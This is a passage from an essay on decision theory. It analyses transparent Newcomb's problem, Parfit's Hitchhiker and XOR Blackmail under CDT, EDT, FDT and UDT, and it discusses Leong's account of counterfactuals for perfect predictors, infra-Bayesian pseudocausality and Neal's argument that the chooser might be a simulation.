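An EDT agent also takes both, since her choice gives her no further evidence about a box she can see into. If she imagines taking both, she concludes that Omega has made a mistake, which is far more plausible than her eyes deceiving her. She again expects $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one.

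This reasoning requires a predictor that could be wrong. If the predictor were infallible, there would be zero probability that the box is full and the agent takes both, and EDT defines no expected payoff for an act with probability zero. Arbital therefore stipulates that Omega could be wrong next time, even though it has been right in every game so far.

In FDT, by contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a model with one variable for what her decision procedure outputs on seeing a full box and another for what it outputs on seeing an empty one. When she sees a full box, she learns that she is setting the first variable. She then imagines each possible output and lets everything that depends on it change, including the forecast and therefore the contents of the box.

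Let q be the probability she assigns to taking both boxes if she sees the large one empty. If her procedure outputs "one box" on seeing the large box full, the predictor fills it with probability 0.99 and mistakenly leaves it empty with probability 0.01.

Value of one box on seeing it full = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

If the procedure outputs "both boxes", the predictor fills the box only by mistake.

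Value of both boxes on seeing it full = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

One-boxing has the higher value for every q between 0 and 1, so the agent leaves the $1,000 when the box is full. When the box is empty, the agent should take the $1,000 (q = 1), because the predictor never asks about that case and taking the money loses nothing. An FDT agent under the full-box rule is therefore a conformist, with an expected payoff of $990,010.

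The agent can see the million, yet she still calculates that taking both boxes would probably result in an empty box. This is strange, but Yudkowsky and Soares accept it. In their account, she regards her present thoughts as the procedure that runs on seeing a full box. The predictor has modelled that procedure, and if it ended in "both boxes", she would probably not be seeing a full box.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions treating this as imagining a mathematical falsehood, namely that a fixed function has a different output. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem, or the kind who takes both. Agents of both kinds could exist, so she could suppose either without reasoning about impossible mathematics. But she would still have to set aside what she has seen for the box's contents to differ under the supposition.

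UDT does so openly. The agent compares all four policies using the beliefs she held before looking, and finds that the conformist's policy has the highest expected payoff. When she sees a full box, she follows that policy's entry for "full" and takes one box. Some writers explain this by telling the agent to forget that she has seen the money. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* describes how its author had used this explanation but came to think it was not the best one. UDT does not need the agent to forget, because she uses her observation only to find the right entry in the policy, not to choose the policy.

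Statements that FDT and UDT agents one-box in the transparent problem assume the full-box rule. Under the empty-box rule, the best policy is the rebel's. A UDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would, and one who sees an empty box takes only that box and gets nothing. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see and under every rule, because the question the predictor asked no longer affects their reasoning by the time they choose.

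Under the two-question rule, choosing a whole policy can also lead to a different result from choosing one output at a time. Suppose an FDT agent sees a full box and believes that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty one. The predictor's second question would then have had an unfavorable answer whatever she does now, so she gains nothing by taking one box and takes both. If she believes that she would take both on seeing a full box, the same reasoning leads her to take both on seeing an empty one. She can end up with $1,000, much like the agent in the coin example who settles for $10 because it expects to have taken $10 on the other result. A UDT agent who compares whole policies takes one box in both cases and gets $1,000,000.

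### Is it irrational to leave the $1,000?

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people who consider the problem think it is rational to take both boxes. They first reply that leaving the $1,000 is equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker. The driver, who detects lies with 99% accuracy, provides a rescue worth $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her $1,000 once he is safe in the city. Likewise, the predictor gives $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 on seeing that both boxes are full. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the thought of betraying a rescuer sways these people when they pay the driver, and that the visible money distracts them when they take both boxes.

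The second suggestion could be used to defend treating the two choices differently, since someone who cares about keeping promises has a reason to pay the driver and no such reason to leave money in a box. But Yudkowsky and Soares use dollar amounts to stand for everything the agent values, so the $1,000 already includes whatever the traveller would feel about cheating the driver. On those terms the two choices have the same structure, and someone who treats them differently must think the story of the driver brings in values that the numbers were supposed to cover.

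Their second argument is that an EDT agent would pay to wear a blindfold. Without knowing what is in the large box, she would take only that box, which would be good evidence that it is full. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account and is right 99% of the time, she expects $990,000 with the blindfold and $11,000 without it, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something at no cost.

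That principle applies to an agent whose surroundings don't react to how she would use the information. The predictor does react to this, so wanting a blindfold isn't necessarily irrational. But a blindfold costs money, and a UDT agent gets the same result without one.

The commitment argument, which appeals to what the agent would have committed to beforehand, seems to persuade people who have no attachment to EDT. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, some favoured taking one box because it pays to commit to doing so. After some discussion, many of them agreed that this reasoning also supports taking one box when both are transparent, where EDT requires taking both. This was a single class, but it suggests that one-boxing in the standard problem does not by itself show that someone is an evidential theorist.

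The remaining argument is that FDT agents end up richer, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this gives the arguments from information and commitment their force. FDT agents nearly always see a full box, while CDT and EDT agents nearly always see an empty one. Gibbard and Harper answer that a good predictor who richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich, and Lewis (1981) quotes them with approval in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. Causal theorists need this answer even when the boxes are closed, but evidential theorists need something like it only when the boxes are transparent.

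Gallow's Erica thinks that her own wealth from the closed boxes counts against Chloe's choice there, but that Fred's $100 does not count against her own choice. She argues that a fair comparison is between people who face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She and Chloe had the same evidence in front of the closed boxes. But Fred could see $100 in his left cup and Erica could see that hers was empty, so she and Fred faced different choices.

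This position is consistent, but it depends on making the comparison after everyone has looked. Before looking, all the contestants have the same evidence, and those who would leave the $10 can expect more money than those who would take it. Erica has to explain why the comparison should be made after looking. A UDT agent makes it before looking, and neither side can show that its choice is right by pointing to payoffs.

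In a blog post that shares Lewis's title, *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz uses a comparison to show what is wrong with arguments from wealth in general. People who fly first class are rich and most people who fly economy are not, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. Schwarz also mentions the transparent boxes, which the philosopher Frank Arntzenius used in 2008 as a case where EDT agents do worse than others.

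The airline example is effective against anyone who thinks that belonging to a rich group is enough to justify a choice, but less effective against FDT. An FDT agent also flies economy, because nobody made the passengers rich by forecasting which ticket they would buy. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor filled the box because of a forecast about the agent's choice.

### When a two-boxer really sees the million

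*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* claims in a footnote that, in the transparent problem, the prediction scenario was real if the agent one-boxes and was not real if she two-boxes. In the column for the full-box rule, this holds for three of the four policies. It fails for the rebel, because she ends up taking one box, which is empty, and the scenario the predictor asked about never happened. The claim is correct only if "one-boxes" means that she would take one box if she saw the million.

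Even on that reading, the claim depends on which rule the predictor uses and requires the predictor to be perfect. Under the empty-box rule, the prediction scenario is real exactly when the agent would take both boxes on seeing that one is empty. If a predictor using the full-box rule is right 99% of the time, one two-boxer in a hundred sees the million.

In Gary Drescher's variant with a digit of π, the agent's choice alone does not determine which scenario she faces, even though the predictor's simulator is infallible. She considers it 10% likely that the digit is zero. The large box is full if either she would take one box on seeing the million or the digit is zero, but not both. An agent who would take both boxes therefore sees the million if the digit is zero.

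| What the agent would do | Chance that the box is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, one if empty | 90% | $900,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | 90% | $900,100 |
| Both if full, one if empty | 10% | $100,100 |
| Both if full, both if empty | 10% | $101,000 |

If each agent gets a new digit and zeros turn up at the expected rate, the million appears to 900 of 1,000 agents who would take one box on seeing it, and to 100 of 1,000 agents who always take both. Those 100 two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 each, more than anyone else, and the other 900 leave with $1,000 each. The footnote's claim therefore fails in both directions, because a two-boxer can find herself in the prediction scenario, and someone who would have taken one box there can find an empty box instead. This doesn't affect the essay's broader point that a possible difference between the two scenarios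 is what makes the predictor counterfactual.

Because of the digit, the payoffs for always taking one box and always taking both match those in the closed-box problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. But an agent who sees the million and takes both learns that the digit is zero, not that the predictor made a mistake. An EDT agent can therefore compare the two acts in front of a full box even though the simulator is infallible, and she takes both, as a CDT agent does. A UDT agent follows the policy worth $900,100 and takes one.

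An FDT agent also takes one box if her model keeps the digit fixed while she imagines different choices. Timeless decision theory went wrong here because it made the choice appear to control the digit. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky proposed treating the contents of the box as a joint effect of the forecast and the digit, so that when the agent imagines choosing differently, the forecast and the contents change but the digit does not. The proposal relied on a distinction between mathematical facts that the agent works out and those that she infers from looking at something physical, such as the box. Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold, because the predictor could prove mathematically that the box will be full and tell the agent so while her eyes are closed, which would put her in the same position as if she had looked.

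EDT agents make a costly version of this mistake in XOR Blackmail, a case by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether it does will send her a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is sound and she would pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she would refuse. The prediction scenario is the one in which she receives the letter. If she would pay, that scenario is real only when the house is sound, and if she would refuse, it is real only when the house has termites.

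An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would be a sign of a sound house and refusing a sign of termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because neither the payment nor the policy behind it affects the termites. If one house in ten has termites, the average damage is $100,000 under either policy. A policy of paying adds an average of $900, since the predictor can collect $1,000 from an EDT agent in the nine out of ten houses that are sound.

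## Predicting a choice in a situation that cannot arise

The payoff calculations so far assume that the predictor's question has an answer for every agent, including agents who never face the situation it is about. If a perfect predictor uses the full-box rule, someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. It isn't obvious what the predictor could be right about in her case, because the rules of the problem imply that she can't be in front of a full box.

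### The hitchhiker who never pays

Parfit's Hitchhiker shows the difficulty most simply because the agent has only one choice. In Chris Leong's online post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a driver takes a stranded traveller out of the desert only if she predicts he would pay her in town, and her predictions are never wrong. The traveller loses 1,000,000 units of utility if she leaves him in the desert and 50 if he pays her. Leong observes that LessWrong's readers largely agree the traveller ought to pay, although the problem is surprisingly hard to define formally.

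To judge the policy of a traveller who never pays, we would like to ask what he would do in town. The driver only takes people who will pay, so if the traveller is in town, he pays. But he never pays, so assuming he is in town leads to a contradiction. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so we can prove both that he would pay in town and that he would refuse. The online reference entry *Perfect Predictor* points out that this makes it unclear what the driver is predicting.

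It doesn't help to say that the driver only needs to see that the hitchhiker is the kind of person who refuses. A person of that kind is someone who would refuse if he were in town, which is the idea that needs explaining. The policy notation has the same problem, because the entry π(town) = refuse needs a meaning for an agent who can't be in town.

Leong considers having the driver instead predict whether this traveller could coherently be in town, and take everyone who could. But if a traveller could not, something about him has to explain why, and the natural candidate is again that he would refuse to pay. Contradictory situations are also all logically equivalent, so if a plan had to be about the situation itself, nobody could plan to do one thing in an impossible town and another in front of an impossible full box.

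### Letting the predictor make mistakes

The contradiction disappears if the driver is sometimes wrong. Leong imagines a random number between 1 and 10,000. If the number is 1, the driver takes the traveller to town whatever he would do there. Otherwise, she predicts perfectly. Suppose the number is 120 and she leaves behind a traveller who would never pay. We can still ask what he would do in town, because if the number had been 1, she would have taken him there and he would have refused to pay.

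This makes almost no difference to a traveller choosing a policy in the desert. Never paying costs him 0.9999 × 1,000,000 = 999,900 on average, and always paying costs 50. Leong objects that agents may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from one with even a very low error rate, so we can't simply apply a verdict about the fallible driver to the infallible one. The objection has more force for a traveller who decides once he is in town. With a fallible driver, he can suppose that he got the lucky number and keep his 50, but with an infallible one he has no such explanation for being in town and about to refuse.

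EDT runs into this difference directly. It values an act using probabilities conditional on the act and on everything the agent has observed:

P(outcome | act, observation) = P(outcome, act, observation) / P(act, observation)

If the predictor is perfect, both probabilities on the right are zero for taking both boxes after seeing a full one. Vanessa Kosoy, a co-founder of infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning agents, notes that EDT is therefore undefined in the transparent problem, and that allowing a small probability of a wrong forecast avoids this. Under the empty-box rule, EDT instead can't evaluate taking one box after seeing that it is empty.

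Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability ε for an agent who would take both on seeing it full. Let r be the agent's probability, before looking, that she would take only one. She then sees a full box and takes both with probability (1 − r)ε, which is positive if ε is positive and r is less than 1. She gets $1,001,000 in every such case, so an EDT agent who sees a full box takes both, whether the predictor makes a mistake once in a hundred games or once in a billion.

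Her preference for two-boxing doesn't weaken as the predictor's mistakes become rarer. It disappears only when ε reaches zero and taking one box is the only act she can evaluate. Adding noise gives EDT a recommendation for a fallible predictor, but however small the noise is, that recommendation doesn't carry over to a perfect one.

### Asking about an input instead of a situation

Leong's own solution keeps the driver perfect but has her forecast how the traveller's decision procedure would respond to the information that he is in town. A traveller who refuses can't be in town, but his decision procedure can still receive that information and will do something in response. Similarly, a chess program can be given an arrangement of pieces that no legal game could produce. It may suggest a move, reject the position or crash, and each of these is a definite response.

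The construction starts with descriptions of the world that leave out how the traveller decides. Each description goes with a sequence of observations that a traveller could make in that world. Leong counts the rules of the problem among these observations, as if an oracle had told them to the traveller. A fixed procedure, which Leong calls the fact-derivation algorithm, converts each sequence into a number that labels one of the descriptions.

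| What the traveller observes | Label | What the label stands for | Who can be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The desert, at the start | 1 | The driver has just arrived | Anyone |
| The desert, then the town | 2 | The driver predicted that he would pay | Only someone who would pay |
| The desert, then still the desert | 3 | The driver predicted that he would refuse | Only someone who would refuse |

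The traveller's decision algorithm avoids the contradiction by taking the label as its input. A never-payer who reasoned from a full description of himself in town would have inconsistent premises, but the number 2 contains no inconsistency. Given 2, the algorithm "always pay" returns "pay", and "never pay" returns "don't pay".

Leong can now define what an agent would do in a situation that is impossible for that agent. A traveller who always pays, for example, could be in town, and his observations there produce the label 2, which for him stands for a consistent world. Leong gives the same label to the never-payer's algorithm and counts its output as what the never-payer would have done in town, without requiring him to be there. If o is the sequence of observations, f the fact-derivation algorithm and d the never-payer's decision algorithm, the driver predicts d(f(o)). The result is "don't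 pay", so she leaves him in the desert.

In a follow-up post, *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong calls an agent compatible with a situation if the agent could be in it. Any compatible agent who makes the observations in the table's second row concludes that he is in town, so the label is not arbitrary. Leong argues that these observations can therefore stand in for the town when the driver asks about someone incompatible with being there. If two different sequences of observations led to the same description, the description would need more detail, because an agent might respond differently to each sequence even if the difference didn't affect the payoffs.

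On this account, a commitment about an impossible situation is a fact about how a procedure responds to an input. Leong adds that the input might still arrive, because the agent's model of the world could be wrong. Acting on the commitment would then leave the agent worse off. For example, a rebel who faces a perfect predictor under the empty-box rule never expects to see an empty box. If she did see one, she would learn that she had been wrong about the predictor, but her policy would still require her to leave with nothing.

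After writing the post, Leong reread the description of UDT and added a note that UDT already uses a very similar technique. In McAllister's formal version of UDT 1.1, the agent estimates how the programs it cares about would run under each mapping from inputs to outputs. An entry in the mapping can therefore affect the payoffs even if the agent never receives that input, as long as the driver's forecast depends on the entry.

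Leong separates working out which situation an input represents from working out what follows from responding to it, two steps that UDT combines. This makes it easier to see that a policy includes responses to observations that would be contradictory for an agent with that policy. Leong presents this as a clarification of UDT more than a rival to it, which seems right.

The account applies only when an agent's own responses keep it out of a situation. UDT isn't designed for cases where a predictor instead admits only agents with a particular source code. The account also doesn't show that the traveller should pay. A CDT traveller's algorithm returns "don't pay" when given the label 2, so the driver correctly leaves him behind.

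Leong also credits the LessWrong user cousin_it with noticing, years earlier, that inconsistent situations can produce spurious counterfactuals. Suppose an agent decides by proving statements such as "if I pay, I will lose everything". If the agent doesn't pay, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole statement true in classical logic. An agent that proves such a statement may therefore refuse to pay, and its refusal makes the statement true.

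A commenter on *A Short Note on UDT* doubted that anything needed replacing. The commenter suggested that, on the usual understanding, the desert and the town are separate scenes, and one can describe either without checking that it is consistent with the other. One can then imagine an agent in town who remembers that the driver expected him not to pay and didn't take him there. This situation is impossible, but the agent in it still has a choice to make.

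Leong replied that such an agent could work out that the situation was impossible. Reasoning beyond that point would require a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Leong suspected that there would be several ways to set one up and no clear reason to prefer any of them, and added that an agent might be unable to use any. But every real agent responds to inputs, which is a good answer for the driver, who needs only the response. The commenter was more concerned with the traveller, and thought that an agent who treats its observations only as positions in a table throws away useful understanding of the world.

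### Changing the problem statement

The transparent boxes raise a further problem, because someone who sees the million has nothing to decide if the predictor is perfect. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Leong tried to restore the choice by erasing some of what the agent knows. If we forget that the box is full, there are two possible cases. An agent who takes one box sees a full box and gets $1,000,000, while an agent who takes both sees an empty one and gets $1,000. We also have to care about whichever agent is there at the end, not only the one who sees the million.

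We can erase too much about how the agent makes decisions. Suppose she gets a further choice afterwards, between $1,000 and $2,000 if she took one box, and between nothing and $10 million if she took both. If we erase everything about how she decides, including that she wants money, then taking both boxes leaves some agents with $1,000 and others with $10,001,000, so we can't say what taking both boxes is worth. To avoid this, Leong compares policies that cover the first choice and both possible later ones. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

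Erasure also has what Leong calls a "slight hitch". To know that a two-boxer ends up with $1,000, we need to know what the predictor forecasts she would do if she faced a full box, which she cannot. Leong settles this by having the predictor consider her response to an input that represents the full box. So erasure depends on the input account and can't replace it.

Leong later came to think that the assumption should be relaxed rather than erased. "You see a full box" becomes "you see a full box, or the predictor simulates you seeing one". A two-boxer now fits the description, since the simulation sees a full box while she sees an empty one. Leong finds it easier to argue that this is still the same problem, but thinks that what counts as the same problem is a matter of social convention and can't be proved.

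One commenter saw no need for any of this, because the predictor could simulate a two-boxer and show the simulation a full box. To make the point, the commenter wrote a short Haskell program in which two-boxing is a consistent outcome. Such a program needs to call the agent's procedure twice, once with "full" to make the forecast and once with whatever the real box contains. If the procedure always returns "both", the predictor leaves the box empty, the second call also returns "both", and the agent gets $1,000.

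Leong replied that the program might be correct and still not settle the matter. A valid proof can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, so anyone who formalises an informal problem has to defend the formalisation as well as the proof. In the usual statement of the problem, the agent herself looks at the full box, and there is no mention that a simulation might be the only one to see it. The commenter answered that the program was the formalisation, with all its premises in view, and asked which of them Leong rejected.

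The disputed premise is that the real agent is looking at $1,000,000. The program shows that a predictor can apply the full-box rule to a two-boxer without contradiction, but it doesn't include this premise. If we add it by requiring that the second call also receive "full", every two-boxer fails the requirement. Leong accepts the commenter's reading and objects only to adopting it without comment. That seems fair, because people who argue about what to do "on seeing the million" often don't notice that they have dropped this requirement.

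The relaxed wording has its own weakness, which Leong had pointed out in 2019. Omega might predict the agent's choice by high-level reasoning, without running a complete simulation. Then, if the agent is a two-boxer, nobody, real or simulated, sees a full box. The input account still works, because one can often work out how a procedure would respond to an input without running it.

### Forecasts that nobody can prove wrong

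A forecast about a situation that cannot arise can be meaningful even if nothing could ever show it to be false. Suppose the driver wrongly predicts that a hitchhiker would refuse to pay. She leaves him in the desert, so he never gets the chance to show that she was mistaken. Work on infra-Bayesianism has turned this observation into a test for when such forecasts cause problems.

An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, or generalisations of such sets, and the agent judges each policy by the worst result its hypothesis allows. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* models a predictor by including a predicted policy in the state of the world. The agent considers every policy the predictor might have predicted. If the agent acts against the predicted policy, the model treats that branch as a logical contradiction and counts no loss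 from it. An earlier version of the theory, in *Belief functions and decision theory*, achieved much the same by giving the agent an infinite reward whenever it contradicted the prediction.

Discarding branches in which the agent's choice contradicts the forecast works well when the box is closed. If the predictor forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and the agent takes one, that branch is discarded. Only accurate forecasts remain, so an agent learns to take one box over repeated games. Under the full-box rule with transparent boxes, however, some false forecasts are never contradicted.

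| What the agent would do | Payoff if the forecast is right | Worst payoff from a forecast that the agent never contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, one if empty | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| One box if full, both if empty (conformist) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty (rebel) | $0 | $0 |
| Both if full, both if empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor mistakes an agent who always takes one box for the rebel, it leaves the box empty. She takes only that box, as the rebel would, and gets nothing. A conformist mistaken for someone who always takes both boxes gets $1,000. Being a conformist and always taking both boxes are therefore equally good when judged by the worst case, although being a conformist is really worth $1,000,000 and always taking both is worth $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

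Informally, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calls a problem pseudocausal if every policy worse than the optimal one differs from it in some event that has positive probability under the worse policy. A problem is not pseudocausal if an agent following some worse policy could never reach a situation where the optimal policy requires a different act.

The full-box rule fails. Someone who always takes both boxes sees an empty box and takes both, as a conformist would. Using the other optimal policy, always taking one box, doesn't help, because the rebel also takes one box after seeing an empty one. The two-question rule also fails because of the rebel. The empty-box rule passes. Its optimal policy is the rebel's, and agents with any other policy either see a full box and take one box or see an empty box and take both, which the rebel would never do.

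Parfit's Hitchhiker fails the test because an agent who would never pay is left in the desert, where he has no choice to make differently. Counterfactual mugging passes because an agent who refuses to pay Omega does so whenever the coin lands tails, which happens half the time, and the optimal policy pays in that case.

A straight predictor always passes the test, because the agent is certain to face the prediction scenario and any difference between two policies there changes what the agent does. Counterfactual predictors can pass or fail, so a difference between the prediction scenario and the real one isn't enough to make a predictor fail.

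*Belief functions and decision theory* explains which perfect predictors cause this problem. Under the empty-box rule, the rebel is prepared to make a bad situation worse, by leaving $1,000 next to an empty box, so that the situation won't arise. If the predictor wrongly forecast that she would take the $1,000, she would face the empty box and prove the forecast wrong. In the Hitchhiker, the traveller is prepared to make a good situation worse, by paying 50 in town, so that he can get there. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that he won't pay, he never reaches town and has no chance to prove the forecast wrong.

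A small chance of error makes the full-box problem pseudocausal. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake for an agent who always takes both, that agent sometimes takes both boxes when the box is full, where a conformist would take one. The infra-Bayesian agent needs repeated games to benefit from this, because the two policies still tie in a single game and the conformist's policy wins only over enough games. Suppose the predictor has wrongly classed a conformist as someone who always takes both, and fills the box by mistake with probability ε. The chance that no full box appears in n games to reveal the error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to one half after about 6,900 games. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* includes a general theorem that, in repeated pseudocausal problems, policies that are optimal in the infra-Bayesian model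 become optimal for the real problem as the agent gives more and more weight to the future.

Kosoy suggested that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in problems that fail the test. A learning agent that observes something its hypothesis rules out has to discard the hypothesis. Kosoy calls an agent that sticks to its original policy even then "too updateless". Leong still expects learning agents to solve such problems. Leong also complained that giving an agent infinite reward for contradicting a forecast only returns the consistency the modeller put in. Kosoy answered that the theory no longer needs the infinite reward, and that what matters is whether an agent can learn to do well in repeated games.

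Kosoy's argument is strong against the rebel's behaviour in front of an unexpected empty box, even though the empty-box rule passes the test. It seems weaker against paying in the Hitchhiker. A traveller who intends to pay expects to reach town, so arriving doesn't contradict his beliefs and gives him no reason to discard them. Kosoy has since qualified the suggestion. In a later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, pseudocausality is not quite the right condition, and an agent that repeatedly faces a perfect predictor that uses the full-box rule would take one box.

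## Whether the person choosing might be the simulation

Leong's relaxed wording of the transparent problem allows the full box to exist only in the predictor's simulation. Anyone who sees $1,000,000 might therefore wonder whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. This matters even to an agent who counts only the effects of her acts, because a simulated agent chooses before the predictor fills the real box and her choice determines what goes in it, while the real agent chooses after it has been filled. If CDT agents have to allow for both possibilities, CDT may recommend taking one box after all.

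The argument has four premises:

- A predictor can be very accurate only if it simulates the agent's thinking in detail.
- A simulation that detailed is conscious.
- The simulated agent can't tell that she is simulated.
- She wants the real agent to get the money.

### Origins of the argument

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, says that he wrote a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson arrived at it independently and published it on his blog in November 2005, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. A blogger called Count Iblis did the same a month later. The philosopher David Lewis came close in 1979, when he suggested that a predictor could copy a person atom for atom and watch what the copy did, but he didn't ask how the person could know that he was not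 the copy.

Aaronson imagines someone standing in front of the boxes who starts thinking about a summer camp, where a counsellor named Andrew scolded him for hiding candy bars. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and decides that an odd number means one box. To foresee his choice, the predictor would have to know about the camp, the counsellor and the train of thought that led to them. Aaronson concludes that predicting this one choice is as hard as predicting anything else about the person. He calls the task "you-complete", after the computer science term "complete", which describes problems that are as hard as any in their class. A predictor that can do it must be running a copy of the person. The person can't tell whether he is the copy by pinching himself, because the copy does the same.

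In a 2006 paper, Neal used the argument to answer Nozick, who had imagined a friend who can see into both boxes and would certainly advise taking both. Neal replied that the friend may not be there if the predictor is simulating only the agent, and that a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box. The same reply applies when the boxes are transparent and the agent can look for herself, because a simulated agent sees whatever the predictor has chosen to show her.

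### One simulation and a closed box

Neal works out the closed-box case in full in his 2026 paper. The predictor scans the agent, simulates her deliberation on a fast computer, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The agent thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and she learns nothing from her choice about which she is. Either way, she wants the real agent to have the money. The table shows what the real agent receives.

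| | Agent is real, simulation took one | Agent is real, simulation took both | Agent is simulated, real agent will take one | Agent is simulated, real agent will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is no longer better in every column, so the dominance argument fails. A CDT agent has to average over the possibilities. The gain depends only on whether she is real, so she doesn't need to estimate what her counterpart does:

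CDT's gain from one-boxing = ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

An EDT agent also treats her choice as evidence about her counterpart's. Let R be the probability that the two choices match. When they differ, the real agent gets $1,001,000 if she took both boxes and nothing if she took only one.

Value of one box = R × $1,000,000 + ½(1 − R) × $1,001,000

Value of both boxes = R × $1,000 + ½(1 − R) × $1,001,000

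EDT's gain from one-boxing = R × $999,000

With a nearly perfect predictor, the gain from taking one box is about twice as large under EDT as under CDT. A CDT agent counts only the effects of her own choice, but the real person and the simulation are both choosing. If both take one box, the total benefit is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000, which matches the gain under EDT.

Neal thinks this removes a major support for EDT. Many people feel strongly that one should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only a simulation can make a predictor that accurate, CDT gives the same advice, so the feeling is no reason to prefer EDT. Neal thinks one should take both boxes if the predictor is less accurate and relies on statistics. He accepts that some will object that the simulation case is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the agent can't be sure that the predictor filled the real box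 before she chose. He would then hold that Newcomb's problem with a very accurate predictor is impossible.

### Three simulations and an eight-cent gain

A predictor whose simulations vary might run several and go with the majority. Neal considers three, and supposes that the real agent and every simulated one take one box with the same probability p, using random devices that work independently of each other. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

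q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real agent's expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

This is highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which gives p ≈ 0.99983. The real agent then takes the extra $1,000 about once in 6,000 games, which is worth roughly 17 cents a game. The risk that two simulations take both boxes and lose her the million costs about 8 cents a game. She therefore expects $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box.

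An agent deciding for herself gets the same answer. She has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs her $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being simulated, in which case her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). She is indifferent between taking one box and taking both at p ≈ 0.99983. She would prefer both boxes if she raised p and one box if she lowered it slightly.

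Eight cents is trivial, but Neal uses it to make a point about identity. Some arguments for one-boxing treat the real and simulated agents as one person who must always make the same choice. If that were true, this mixture could not do better than making one choice with certainty. The agents here share a policy, but it can lead them to act differently.

### When the predictor only sometimes simulates

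The probability that the person choosing is a simulation is harder to determine when the predictor may not run one. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that tosses a coin before forecasting. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it runs no simulation and decides at random whether to fill the box. The predictor is therefore right 75% of the time, so taking one box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000.

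Estimating the chance that an agent facing this predictor is the simulation resembles Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, without remembering the earlier waking. "Halfers" say that the agent has learned nothing about the coin, since she was bound to face the boxes either way. Tails therefore still has probability ½, which she splits equally between being real and being simulated, so her chance of being simulated is ¼. "Thirders" count the expected number of agents in each position. Real on heads, real on tails and simulated on tails are then equally likely, so the chance is ⅓. Neal's 2006 paper also defends the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty.

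The dispute between halfers and thirders doesn't affect the choice here. For a halfer following CDT, taking one box has an expected gain over taking both of ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250. For a thirder, the gain is about $332,667. With a closed box, taking one box is better as long as the agent thinks the chance of being simulated is more than 1 in 1,001.

### Looking into a full box

Neal says little about transparent boxes. He notes that supporters of CDT and EDT alike widely favour taking both boxes, while some people who follow neither theory, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, would take one. He also says such cases are not entirely coherent, because the predictor can't be right about the rebel. But the rebel is a problem only for a predictor that has to match her real choice, so the argument can still apply under the full-box rule.

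Suppose the predictor makes no mistakes and runs one simulation, in which the agent sees a full box. An agent now sees a full box and gives probability w to being real. She expects the real agent to take one box on seeing it full and both on seeing it empty. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box means that the real agent finds a full box and leaves with $1,000,000. Taking both means that the real agent finds an empty one and leaves with $1,000. Therefore:

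CDT's gain from one-boxing = (1 − w) × $999,000 − w × $1,000

This is positive whenever w is below 0.999, so a CDT agent would take both boxes only if she were at least 99.9% sure that she is real.

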